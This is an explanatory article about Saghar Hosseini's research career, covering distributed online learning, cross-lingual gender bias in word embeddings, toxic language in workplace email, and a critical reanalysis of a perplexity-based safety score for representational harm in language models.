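# Saghar Hosseini and the measurement of toxicity, bias and representational harm in language models at Microsoft and Meta

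## Training, employers and the questions she worked on

Saghar Hosseini has worked on measuring harmful language in AI systems, meaning abuse, stereotypes, and output that treats some groups worse than others. She earned a doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics from the University of Washington in 2016, later built language software at Microsoft Research, and by late 2023 was at Meta, which owns Facebook. Most of her work on harm concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting the next word.

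People who test language models before release have no agreed score for demeaning language. Saghar Hosseini's author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, lists four papers that bear on this problem. In 2020 and 2021 she and her co-authors studied toxic remarks in workplace email and gender bias that transfers between languages. In 2023 she was first author of a paper that proposed a new score and applied it to 24 models, and one of ten authors of ROBBIE, a comparison of six tests of bias and toxicity. These papers measure different things under similar names, so a reader comparing their results has to keep track of what each one measures.

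With no interviews or essays available, the best evidence for how she sees her own research is a three-sentence biography on an undated speaker page, Underline's *Saghar Hosseini*. The rest has to come from her papers, nearly all of which she wrote with others, so credit for their results belongs to the teams.

### From Seattle to Meta

Hosseini is a common surname, including in machine learning, so sources about her need careful checking. Her dissertation, *Learning in Complex Dynamic Systems* (Hosseini Sianaki, 2016), gives her name in three forms: "Saghar Hosseini Sianaki" on the title page, "Hosseinisianaki" on the copyright line and "Saghar Hosseini" above the abstract. The university library's record (Hosseinisianaki, 2016) uses the second form and lists March 2016 as the submission date and Mehran Mesbahi as the adviser. She had spent four years in Mesbahi's group, the Robotics, Aerospace,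 and Information Networks (RAIN) lab.

Two documents connect the aerospace student to the language researcher. The first is Mesbahi's alumni list, on RAIN Lab's *Research Group* page, which lists a Saghar Hosseini with a 2016 doctorate as a senior researcher at Microsoft Research. The newest degrees on the list date from 2021, so it doesn't show where she works now. The second is a Microsoft patent, Hosseinisianaki, Wang and colleagues (2020), *Purpose detection in communications using machine learning*. Its five inventors also wrote a conference paper on the same subject, Wang, Hosseini and colleagues (2019), *Context-Aware Intent Identification in Email Conversations*, which she signed as Saghar Hosseini.

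Microsoft filed the patent application on 29 April 2019, the earliest firm date for her time at the company. What she did in the three years after the thesis, her first post at Microsoft and the month she started it are all unknown.

A Meta AI publication list credits Hosseini on the ROBBIE paper in an entry dated 5 November 2023, which suggests she had joined Meta by that autumn. In her Underline biography, she describes herself as a senior research scientist at Meta working on responsible generative AI. Both talks on that page are from 2023, so the biography is weak evidence for anything later. She may still be at Meta, but her role in 2025 and 2026 is not established.

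### Agents, neighbours and regret

The thesis is about machines that must act before they have all the relevant information. One half deals with energy, including how a solar-powered drone should fly to see as much ground as possible without draining its battery, and how a cooling system should run when the price of electricity keeps changing. The other half deals with networks, and much of it is joint work with Mesbahi and Airlie Chapman, a colleague in the lab. *Online Distributed Optimization on Dynamic Networks* (Hosseini, Chapman and Mesbahi, 2014) considers a group of agents, such as sensors, that share one problem although each sees only part of it. Every agent i has its own cost function f_i, and the goal is to find the decision x with the lowest average cost across the group. No central computer collects the data, so each agent keeps a running total of the directions in which its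 costs fall. At every step it blends that total with its neighbours' totals, adds the latest direction, and revises its decision. Links between agents may come and go, as long as the links that appear over some fixed number of steps, taken together, give every agent a path to every other.

Some neighbours are more reliable than others, so the agents also adjust how much weight they give each one. After each step, an agent multiplies the weight on each link by β raised to the power of that neighbour's latest loss, where β is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Suppose β is 0.5 and a sensor has a single neighbour, which somebody is jamming. The two weights start equal. The sensor's own loss is 0, which leaves its weight unchanged before rescaling, and the neighbour's loss is 1, which halves its weight. After rescaling, the weights are two thirds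 and one third. After a second round with the same losses, they are four fifths and one fifth. This relies on neighbours sharing their losses, which Hosseini and colleagues list as their main assumption.

How would one tell whether such a method works? The costs may change in any way at all, so there is no fixed right answer to compare with. The usual yardstick in this field is regret. At each step t the agent commits to a decision x(t), and only afterwards finds out the cost function f_t and what the decision cost. Let x* be the single decision that would have had the lowest total cost over all T steps, chosen with hindsight. Then

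R_T = Σ [f_t(x(t)) − f_t(x*)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

Suppose an agent guesses a temperature three times, and its loss each time is the square of its error. It guesses 0, 2 and 3 degrees, and the readings are 2, 4 and 6. The best fixed guess in hindsight is 4, the average of the readings.

| Step | Guess | Reading | Cost of the guess | Cost of always guessing 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
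| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | | | 17 | 8 | 9 |

The regret is 9, or 3 per step. A method is considered good if regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. R_T/T then shrinks towards zero, and the agent eventually does about as well, on average, as the best fixed choice. Hosseini and colleagues proved that each agent's regret stays below a constant times √T. With four times as many steps, this bound doubles, so the bound on regret per step halves. The constant grows with the number of agents and shrinks as the network becomes better connected. Showing how regret depends on the shape of the network was a main aim of the work.

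Low regret doesn't guarantee good decisions. In the table, even the best fixed guess is two degrees off on two of the three occasions, because the temperature keeps climbing. Hosseini, Chapman and Mesbahi acknowledge in a footnote to a companion paper, *Online Distributed ADMM on Networks* (2014), that people often meet the idea of regret with some scepticism. In that paper they gave each agent private constraints as well as private costs, and worked through an example in which a team of vehicles fights a forest fire in formation. They extended regret to the whole network under these constraints and called it social regret.

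In the last technical chapter of her dissertation, Hosseini Sianaki used hourly records of retweets among more than 18,500 Twitter users in the six weeks before the 2010 US congressional elections to estimate which of three political communities each user belonged to. Simple models of how neighbours influence each other's opinions did not improve the estimates, but a more complex one helped slightly. Matching the communities to parties would have required analysing the content of the retweets, which she left out of scope. At the end of the thesis she planned more work on distributed learning, and the later biography does not connect any of this to her research on bias.

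### Data unlike the training data

Hosseini worked on language at Microsoft from the first paper that can be traced. In it, Wang and colleagues tried to identify the purpose of individual sentences in workplace email, so that a program could, for instance, create a to-do item or set up a meeting. The patent gives the example "I'll send the report by end of day", which is a promise to act. Its other categories include requests for information, reminders of meetings, and thanks. Earlier systems often used only the sentence itself. The team found that the model performed significantly better when it also used the surrounding message and related that context to the sentence.

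A year later, in *Speak to your Parser*, Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020) studied programs that translate English questions into database queries. They tested whether a model could repair a faulty query using a person's explanation, in ordinary words, of what was wrong with it. The best model correctly repaired 25.1% of the queries, while they estimated that people would repair 81.5%.

In her Underline biography, Hosseini describes her work at Microsoft as building systems for language understanding and "tackling out-of-distribution challenges" in them. Out-of-distribution data is data unlike what a model was trained on. Her examples include domain adaptation and compositional generalization. Domain adaptation could mean making a model trained on news articles work on email, while compositional generalization means handling new combinations of familiar parts. *Compositional Generalization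 for Natural Language Interfaces to Web APIs* (2021) tests the latter with Okapi, a dataset of 22,508 English questions paired with commands to web services. Models are trained on simple commands, then tested on longer ones that combine the same pieces in new ways.

Her remaining example is the transfer of societal bias, both in language models and in techniques that carry a model from one language to another. It concerns fairness, while the first two are failures of competence, but the mechanism is similar. A developer trains a model on English, where data is plentiful, and uses it on Spanish. The model's useful skills carry over, and so do any associations it learned from English between certain jobs and men. Hosseini studied this directly with Zhao, Mukherjee and other colleagues in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2020).

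That sentence in the biography is the documented link between her work on language and her work on bias. The link is weak, because she wrote the sentence after leaving Microsoft, and short biographies tend to make a career look more planned than it was. Still, the 2021 study of toxic email also fits the description. Part of its purpose was to show why datasets of hate speech and offensive language from elsewhere are a poor basis for detecting toxicity at work.

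### Words for harm

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. It generates text by selecting a likely word, adding it and repeating the process. Testers can therefore have the model generate text and judge the output, as in the ROBBIE tests, or give it finished sentences and measure how probable they are under the model, as in Hosseini's 2023 score.

Tests can produce many thousands of outputs, usually too many for people to judge, so testers use a classifier, a model that assigns a text to a category. The email tool was a classifier whose categories were purposes such as "promise" or "request". A toxicity classifier has categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic", often with a probability attached. It learns them from examples that people have labelled, so gaps and biases in those examples affect its results.

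Toxicity here means rude, hateful or demeaning content in a text. Bias is a difference in how a system treats demographic groups, though each paper has its own definition. Lower toxicity doesn't always mean less bias. Suppose a tester gives a model the openings of sentences about two religions, and 9% of the completions are hostile for each. The model is toxic but, on this one measure, not biased. If the figures are 1% and 5%, it is less toxic overall but clearly biased.

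In the 2023 paper, representational harm is the systematic association of marginalized groups with negative perceptions and stereotypes. It can occur without offensive language. For example, "Women are so good with people that it seems kinder to leave the engineering to men" is courteous, even complimentary, but it stereotypes women as unfit for engineering. Text can also be toxic without stereotyping any group, as in "Shut up, you useless idiot, nobody asked you." A classifier that learned toxicity mainly from insults and slurs will probably catch that insult and may well pass the sentence about women as harmless. Human raters could disagree about the sentence about women too, since some would call it demeaning and therefore toxic. Researchers use the term implicit hate for demeaning statements about a group that contain no slurs or openly offensive words.

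## Gender bias across languages and toxic language in workplace email

Ahmed Hassan Awadallah co-authored most of Hosseini's language work at Microsoft, including the gender bias paper, the toxic email paper, Okapi and the study of faulty database queries. Forward Future's short biography, *Ahmed Awadallah*, mentions early projects in productivity, web search and language understanding, which fits the email work. He lists the 2020 Karen Spärck Jones Award, for contributions to language processing and information retrieval, on his Microsoft page. He is now a partner research manager at Microsoft Research, where, according to Microsoft, he works on AutoGen, a system for coordinating AI agents, and on small language models such as Phi-4-reasoning. Jieyu Zhao and Meghana Moorthy Bhat, the first authors on the gender bias and toxic email papers, did most of their work as interns.

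### Words as points in space

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. A program computes these numbers from the words that appear near each word in a large body of text, so words with similar uses end up close together. For example, "nurse" is near "hospital", and if the text mentions mostly female nurses, "nurse" is also nearer to "she" than to "he".

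Separately trained English and Spanish embeddings have unrelated coordinates. To align them, a program uses known translations to compute a map that moves the Spanish points so that "perro" lands near "dog". The English points stay where they are, which makes English the target. A classifier trained on English points can then take Spanish ones as input. Developers usually choose English as the target. In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2020), Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues tested how that choice affects gender bias.

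Their measure, inBias, compares the two forms of an occupation word:

inBias = (1/N) Σ |dis(M_i, S_M) − dis(F_i, S_F)|, summed over i = 1, …, N.

M_i and F_i are the masculine and feminine forms of occupation i, and S_M and S_F are sets of masculine and feminine seed words, such as "he" and "she". The distance dis(w, S) is the average of 1 − cos(w, s) over the seed words s in S, where cos(w, s) is the cosine of the angle between the vectors for w and s and equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

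The Spanish words "doctor" and "doctora" can illustrate the measure, with one seed word each and invented numbers. If the cosine between "doctor" and "él" (he) is 0.50 and the cosine between "doctora" and "ella" (she) is 0.38, the distances are 0.50 and 0.62, and the pair adds their difference, 0.12, to the sum. If alignment moves "doctora" until its cosine with "ella" is 0.45, the pair adds only 0.05. In English, "doctor" serves as both the masculine and the feminine word. The measure uses the absolute difference, so a gap in women's favour counts as much as one in men's.

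Zhao and colleagues assembled 257 occupation pairs and 10 seed pairs in English, Spanish, German and French, using online translation for the last three. Each row of the table is a language, and each column is a target language. Where the two match, the score is for the original embedding.

| Language | English | Spanish | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0830 | 0.0639 | 0.0699 | 0.0628 |
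| Spanish | 0.0889 | 0.0803 | 0.0634 | 0.0642 |
| German | 0.1124 | 0.0716 | 0.1079 | 0.0805 |
| French | 0.1027 | 0.0768 | 0.0782 | 0.0940 |

Aligning an embedding to a language with grammatical gender always lowered the score, and aligning one to English always raised it, although only the increase for Spanish was statistically significant. The score can change because the alignment method can stretch the space as well as rotate it, and the best stretch depends on the target language. Rotation alone would preserve the angles between words. In the original Spanish embedding, feminine job words are further from the female seed words than masculine job words are from the male seed words. Aligning Spanish to German made these distances more even. One plausible reason is that German, like Spanish, usually has two forms for a job, while English often has one. Zhao and colleagues did not test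 that explanation, and their Turkish result complicates it. Turkish has no grammatical gender, yet aligning English to Turkish cut the score to 0.0592, the lowest for English with any target. That alignment was also much less accurate, with translation accuracy of about 53%, compared with around 80% for the other targets.

The score also depends on which words are measured. The largest gaps in English came from pairs such as "waiter" and "waitress", which state the gender. Moving English into Spanish space reduced the score by about 25% for such pairs, but by only 16% for words like "doctor" and "teacher". The 16% figure is more relevant to stereotypes of doctors.

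### Guessing a job from a biography

In a second test, closer to an application, Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's occupations from short online biographies, after removing names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr." They had 397,907 biographies in English, 82,863 in Spanish, 59,490 in French and 12,976 in German. They measured the gap as the absolute difference in accuracy between men and women, averaged across occupations. With the original Spanish embedding, the gap was 6.56 percentage points. It rose to 7.13 with English as the target, and fell to 5.51 with German and 4.32 with French.

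For transfer, they trained the classifier on English biographies and adjusted it with a fifth of the Spanish ones. They later recommended aligning to a language with grammatical gender, but at first the gap was smaller in English space (2.83 points) than in Spanish space (3.49). They then balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation, to separate the effect of the embeddings from that of the biographies. This time the gap was 7.97 in English space, 4.53 in Spanish space, and smallest in German space, at 4.07. In this experiment, then, aligning to German instead of English narrowed the gap but lowered accuracy from 39% to 34%, with a drop for both women and men.

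A score like inBias may be a poor substitute for a test like this one. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared the most common embedding measure, WEAT, with bias in working systems across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, and found no reliable correlation. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two kinds of measure had mostly covered different biases. When they matched the words, some correlations became moderate to high and others stayed near zero. Neither team tested inBias, but I doubt it is an exception, and the biography results deserve more weight than the table of distances.

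Zhao and colleagues also tried multilingual BERT, a single model trained on many languages. It needs no alignment, so developers have no alignment target to choose. Accuracy on the Spanish biographies after transfer from English rose to 67%, and the gap was 5.48 points. Today's chatbots are far more like this model than like aligned embeddings, so choosing a target to reduce bias is a dated remedy, but the bias is still a problem.

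### Bias in later multilingual models

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, studied programs that rate how positive a text is. They changed one word in a sentence, such as "him" to "her" in a remark about an irritating conversation, and compared the ratings. Across five languages, models trained on many languages and then on English reviews were usually more biased than models built for one language. Racial bias was more common than gender bias, and on average it never disadvantaged the privileged group.

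The single-language models showed less gender bias in English, Chinese and Japanese, and more in Spanish and German. Grammatical gender seems to matter here too, but the direction doesn't match the embedding study, where English became less biased when mapped into the Spanish embedding space. The two studies used different systems and measures, so neither result refutes the other, but it isn't safe to generalize that languages with grammatical gender reduce bias.

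*Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) presents contrary evidence about multilingual training. Researchers trained six models from scratch and found that, in all five languages tested, the multilingual ones were less biased than single-language models trained on the same amount of text.

It is also unclear how far models show the same stereotypes in different languages. Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, tested 24 models in English and 29 other European languages and found the same strongest stereotypes throughout, with women as beautiful, empathetic and neat, and men as leaders, strong, tough and professional. However, they translated and expanded one existing list of 16 stereotypes, so they could easily have missed a stereotype peculiar to one country. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares English and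 Swahili, supports the opposite view, that bias "transforms rather than transfers". Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, switched off individual features linked to stereotypes inside three models and found that only 6–18% of these features had similar effects across languages. This suggests that models do not simply carry one set of biases from English into other languages.

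Grammar can distort tests of gender bias. After "Ella es" (she is), a Spanish model may choose "ingeniera" over "ingeniero" only because the ending agrees with the pronoun. In *From Language to Country to Valence*, Sun (2026) left both the pronoun and the job blank. On a measure of how lopsided the models' choices were, gender averaged 0.310 in Spanish and 0.247 in English, compared with 0.246 expected from coin flips. Consistently choosing against the stereotype can also raise the score, so the Spanish figure alone doesn't show that the models favour stereotypes.

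There is less research on remedies. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, reviewed 106 papers and found that most measured bias without testing ways to reduce it. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, tested remedies on seven models and 20 languages. Training against bias or toxicity in English could help in other languages, but it often made the writing worse. In one case, a model stopped giving a toxic reply to a German prompt but no longer replied in German. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) later revived the alignment idea in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*. They built a shared space from translated TED talks and removed bias there, which improved transfer across four languages.

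### What counts as toxic at work

Hosseini's next paper on harm, *Say 'YES' to Positivity* (Bhat, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021), dealt with the gap between toxic language on public websites and in the office, in English only. Its sentences come from the Avocado collection of 938,035 anonymized emails from an information technology company. Only 0.29% of a random batch of about 800 sentences were toxic, so the team used existing detectors, word lists and then their own classifier to pick likely candidates for people to read. The resulting dataset, ToxiScope, has 10,110 sentences. The paper's tables list 1,210 of them as toxic, but its text gives 1,120, which is probably a slip.

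The table lists their three toxic categories. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The last column gives the share of toxic test sentences that the team's best model detected when it also had the previous email.

| Category | What it includes | Sentences | Agreement | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impolite | Sarcasm, stereotypes, rudeness, bossy orders, "we are all victims" appeals | 859 | 0.29 | 37% |
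| Negative gossip | Mocking or complaining about an absent person | 246 | 0.32 | 45% |
| Offensive | Profanity, discrimination, bullying, violence, harassment | 105 | 0.77 | 80% |

Raters agreed well on which sentences were offensive, and the model caught most of them, but these sentences make up less than a tenth of the toxic material, which is a problem for anyone hoping to automate detection. Raters agreed much more on whether a sentence was toxic at all than on whether it was impolite or gossip, so they apparently often recognized toxicity without agreeing on its type. The paper gives agreement on overall toxicity as 0.718 in the text and 0.77 in a table.

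Three of the 76 annotators read each sentence, and one vote was enough to label it toxic. Bhat and colleagues chose this rule to respect differences in background and culture. An invented email shows its effect: "Thanks for finally getting this to me." If the recipient missed two deadlines, this is probably sarcasm, which counts as impolite. If a supplier caused the delay, it may be plain relief. The previous email could settle it, and annotators found such context helpful in 41% of cases. But if one reader in five would object even with the context, at least one of three randomly chosen readers would object 49% of the time, and the sentence would be labeled toxic. Under a majority rule, that would happen only about 10% of the time. Neither rule is obviously right, but a model trained on labels from the one-vote rule learns a very inclusive idea of toxicity.

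The team compared simple word-count classifiers, the context-aware network from the earlier study of email purposes, and two versions of BERT. The best, BERT with an extra layer, caught 43% of toxic sentences overall and labeled 99.25% of the clean ones correctly. A linear classifier caught 31%, and the context-aware network caught 12%. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw, caught 22%. BERT models trained on Wikipedia comments instead of email caught only 16–17%. Training on microaggressions (subtle slights), taken mostly from social media, worked better, at 32–37%, but not as well as training on email.

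*Compositional Generalization for Natural Language Interfaces to Web APIs*, from the same year, introduced Okapi, a dataset that revealed models' weakness on unfamiliar data, especially longer commands. Its questions correspond to 9,019 distinct commands, known as API calls, for documents, email and calendars. A call might combine a search term, a filter and a sorting order. Hosseini, Awadallah and Yu Su trained models on calls with two or three such parts and tested them on calls with four to seven. The best model got about 15% exactly right, and most of those had only four parts. When the test calls were of ordinary length but combined the parts in new ways, the best model reached 83% on documents.

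### False alarms and the privacy of staff

Toxic email is so rare that even a detector with a small error rate would wrongly flag many employees. If 0.29% of sentences are toxic, 100,000 sentences would include 290 toxic ones, and the best model would catch about 125 of them. It passes 99.25% of clean sentences, so it would also flag about 750 of the 99,710 clean ones, and roughly six in seven flags would be false. This estimate is rough because the 0.29% rests on two or three sentences, and the team measured the error rate on a test set rich in suspicious sentences, which may be harder to judge than ordinary email.

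Toxicity detectors make some predictable errors. Programmers often criticize their own work, and *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions* (2020) describes detectors mistaking this self-deprecation for abuse. A review of the same field, *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), cites evidence that Perspective API disproportionately flags African American Vernacular English as toxic. Bhat and colleagues recruited annotators from four countries to reduce bias, but they wanted further checks on the dataset before anyone deployed a model.

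They considered it high-stakes to report employees to managers or human resources, because a false alarm could damage a reputation and force someone to defend an innocent remark. Private feedback on a draft carries less risk, though frequent errors would annoy people. They suggested letting employees dispute the system's predictions.

They were less convincing on privacy. They acknowledged that most workplaces don't guarantee privacy on company systems, then pointed to privacy-preserving machine learning and to existing email tools that, in their view, respect it. Such techniques may limit who reads the messages, but they don't settle whether staff agreed to the monitoring. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), on detecting manipulation in conversations, addresses consent more directly. It recommends telling users how the tool works and letting them opt out or give consent, and warns that wrongly flagging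 healthy disagreement could discourage people from speaking freely.

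## The 2023 safety score for representational harm

The email classifier missed most impolite remarks and gossip. Hosseini's next paper on harm, *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (2023), written with Palangi and Awadallah, used a measure that needs no classifier. This measure, the safety score, compares how probable demeaning and harmless sentences about the same group are under a language model. They calculated it for 24 models.

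Hosseini did this work at Microsoft Research but published it after moving to Meta. She and her colleagues presented it on 14 July 2023 at TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language processing. The workshop version lists her affiliations as Microsoft Research and Meta AI, so she was at Meta by that summer, a few months before the ROBBIE entry.

Hamid Palangi, the second author, had also worked on ToxiGen, the dataset the score is based on. An undated profile, ACL's *User:Hpalangi*, describes him as a senior researcher at Microsoft Research who works on language and on reasoning across language and vision. He now has an author page at Google Research, *Hamid Palangi*, which lists a paper testing whether forecasting systems can explain their predictions. He has also kept working on safety, and Hugging Face's *Hamid Palangi* lists papers on jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to break its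 rules) and on community voices in online safety.

### Deciding what to measure

The paper follows measurement modelling, a social science approach in which researchers first state what they want to measure (conceptualization) and then how they will turn it into a number (operationalization). Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had recommended this approach in 2021, in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, after finding problems in four popular tests of stereotyping. Two of these, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, are meant to compare a stereotypical sentence with a slightly altered one, but some of the sentences contain no meaningful stereotype. The makers of CrowS-Pairs advise against using it.

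For the first stage, Hosseini and colleagues defined representational harm in terms of negative stereotypes about marginalized groups. They chose 13 groups that often face prejudice in the United States: Black, Asian, Chinese, Native American, Latino, Mexican, Middle Eastern, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people, women, and people with mental or physical disabilities.

Many earlier tests compared a minority with a majority, for example by swapping "women" for "men" in a sentence. Hosseini and colleagues avoided this because social psychologists may never agree on what makes a group a majority or a minority. Their score instead compares harmful and harmless sentences about one group at a time, so a low score for women can't show that a model treats women worse than men.

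### Where the sentences came from

For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to generate examples of implicit hate, which is hard to collect because searches for slurs don't find it. For each group, they gathered harmless sentences from news and blogs, and demeaning ones from hate forums and Reddit. Given a few examples, GPT-3 generated similar sentences, and the team added the best of these to the pool of examples. The final dataset has 274,186 statements, about half meant to be toxic, and 98.2% of them free of profanity and slurs.

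For 14,174 of these they used a method called ALICE, which pits GPT-3 against a toxicity classifier. At each step it adds, with equal weight, the log-probability of the next word under GPT-3 and the log-probability that the classifier will mislabel the text. This produces toxic sentences that the classifier is likely to label harmless, and harmless ones that it is likely to label toxic. ALICE also made the intended labels less reliable. In one comparison, people agreed that a sentence was toxic for 68% of toxic prompts without ALICE and only 40% with it.

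The score therefore needs human ratings. Three people rated each sentence from 1 (clearly benign) to 5 (very offensive). In a first batch of 792 sentences, all three agreed on whether a sentence was toxic, ambiguous or non-toxic 55% of the time, and at least two agreed 93% of the time. Hartvigsen and colleagues later collected ratings for about 10,000 sentences. Hosseini and colleagues kept the 6,541 for which all the raters agreed on which group the sentence was about. They counted ratings of 4 and 5 as harmful and 1 to 3 as benign, although Hartvigsen and colleagues had treated 3 as ambiguous. Meta later used the filtered set to test Llama 2.

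### From perplexity to a score

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a sentence W of |W| words,

P(W) = exp(−(1/|W|) Σ log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1})),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word after the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1/40, the perplexity is 40. (In practice the units are tokens, which can be pieces of words.)

BERT and similar models fill in blanks using the words on both sides, so they have no next-word probability. The team used pseudo-perplexity for them instead, which is calculated by hiding each word in turn and measuring how well the model predicts it from the rest of the sentence.

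They then divided each sentence's perplexity by its toxicity rating and compared every harmful sentence about a group with every benign one. A pair scores 1 if the harmful sentence has the higher scaled perplexity, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. With n harmful and m benign sentences, U is the total over all pairs, and the safety score is

S = U/(nm).

S is the share of pairs in which the harmful sentence has the higher scaled perplexity. Hosseini and colleagues call a score of 1 ideal and say that a score of 0 means every benign sentence is less likely than the harmful ones.

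That reading of 0 would be correct if perplexity weren't divided by the harm rating. Suppose a harmful sentence has a perplexity of 60 and a rating of 5, while a benign one has a perplexity of 40 and a rating of 1. The scaled values are 12 and 40, so the pair counts against the model even though the harmful sentence is less likely. For the pair to count in the model's favor, the harmful sentence would need a perplexity above 200. Hosseini and colleagues divided by the rating to emphasize the more harmful statements. A stricter standard for those statements is defensible, but it means that S no longer shows which kind of sentence is more likely.

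### Why 0.5 is not a neutral mark

The paper reports averages and standard deviations of log-perplexity, which allow a rough estimate of the division's effect, although this calculation is not in the paper. For the GPT-2 family, the average is 3.45 for benign sentences and 3.67 for harmful ones, with standard deviations of 1.09 and 1.10. If both follow normal distributions, the log-perplexity of a random harmful sentence exceeds that of a random benign one by 0.22 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1.09² + 1.10²) ≈ 1.55. The harmful sentence then has the higher perplexity in about 56% of pairs.

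Dividing by the ratings subtracts the logarithm of their ratio from the gap. Elsewhere in the paper, Hosseini and colleagues use 2.25 as the average ratio of harmful to benign ratings. Since ln 2.25 ≈ 0.81, the average gap becomes −0.59 and the share drops to about 35%. If both kinds of sentence were equally likely and the spreads stayed the same, a model would score about 0.30. A score of 0.35 can therefore come from a model that slightly favours benign sentences.

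The table repeats the estimate for each family of models. The last column averages the published scores.

| Family | Estimate without ratings | Estimate with ratings | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| XLNet | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| BERT, cased | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| BERT, uncased | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| ELECTRA | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
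| ALBERT | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

The estimates are too high by 0.06 to 0.09, perhaps because a single average ratio doesn't account for pairs with ratings of 5 and 1. But they still put RoBERTa and ALBERT ahead. Without the ratings, all the model families score nearly the same. Most of the gap may come from RoBERTa's and ALBERT's perplexities varying more from sentence to sentence. These two families have the widest spreads, up to 1.95 against 1.1 for GPT-2, so subtracting 0.81 reverses fewer of their pairs. Hosseini and colleagues suggest instead that news and stories in RoBERTa's training data may have made it safer, and they point to ALBERT's deep design.

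A bug may have contributed to those spreads. In the code that Microsoft released with the paper, the pseudo-perplexity function receives each model's own mask token, the marker for a hidden word, but always inserts token number 103, which is BERT's mask token. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, token 103 is an ordinary token, so the function would replace the hidden word with unrelated text instead of a mask. The published scores may not have come from exactly this code. The released version discards results that are not statistically significant, but the paper's table includes a score of 0.497 for one model and group, which is not significantly different from 0.5 with a sample of 6,541 sentences.

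### Groups, model size and shape

Averaged over the 24 models, scores were highest for Jewish and Asian people (both 0.41), Chinese people (0.40) and Black people (0.36). They were lowest, at about 0.25, for women and for people with mental or physical disabilities. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models are less likely to embed harmful content about the four highest-scoring groups.

That comparison is shaky because each group's score comes from different sentences. In ToxiGen as a whole, harmful statements are longer on average than benign ones only for women, Latinos and Mexicans. Longer sentences give a model more context, which tends to lower perplexity, and all three groups score below average. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two disability groups score just as low and their harmful statements aren't longer on average.

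The groups rank differently when the measure is based on text the models wrote themselves. The team had seven models generate statements about each group, and used a classifier to count how many showed positive or neutral regard. For GPT-2-xl, the largest GPT-2 model, Black people have the second-highest safety score of the 13 groups but the third-lowest share of positive or neutral statements, at 55%. Women have the third-lowest safety score but the third-highest share, at 71%. The regard classifier is itself biased, so its results can't show which ranking is right, but a developer deciding which group needs attention would reach opposite conclusions from the two measures.

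Larger models scored lower in most families, though often only slightly. RoBERTa's base version scored 0.375 and its large version 0.318, while the four main GPT-2 models all scored between 0.280 and 0.289. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that bigger models can memorize more of the implicit toxicity in their training data. RoBERTa's large version also has much narrower spreads, which would lower its score even without this effect.

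They also asked whether a model's depth (the number of layers) or width (the size of each layer) affects its score. To test this, they used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Among students of BERT, the score had a correlation of −0.92 with width and −0.10 with depth, so they recommend prioritizing depth over width.

The scores seem to support more modest advice. Narrow models score higher, but the results don't show that deep ones are safer. All the BERT students score between 0.283 and 0.322, and the teacher scores 0.303. Going from 2 to 12 layers raised the score of the narrowest students from 0.307 to 0.322, but lowered that of the widest from 0.301 to 0.283. The near-zero correlation with depth doesn't show these opposite trends.

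For GPT-2, the team trained 23 students itself. The correlations were weaker, at −0.38 for width and 0.35 for depth, and the students with the highest safety scores were poor language models. The best scored 0.375, compared with the teacher's 0.289, but its average perplexity on ordinary text was 75, compared with the teacher's 26. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They also propose using the score as a training objective, which would be risky if a model can raise it by getting worse at predicting language.

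### Comparison with other measures

The team also tested the score on Implicit Hate, a collection of tweets. The tweets have no toxicity ratings, so the team rated every benign tweet 1 and every hateful one 2.25. Across the 24 models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.68. The team calls this almost linear, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and some of the agreement may come from applying the same kind of division to the same models.

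An example result stored with Microsoft's code shows how much the assigned ratings may affect the score. According to a comment in the code, all Implicit Hate sentences have a rating of 1, so dividing by the rating has no effect. The stored score is 0.447. The file doesn't name the model, but the last command in the accompanying script runs GPT-2 on this dataset. GPT-2's published score on the dataset is 0.260.

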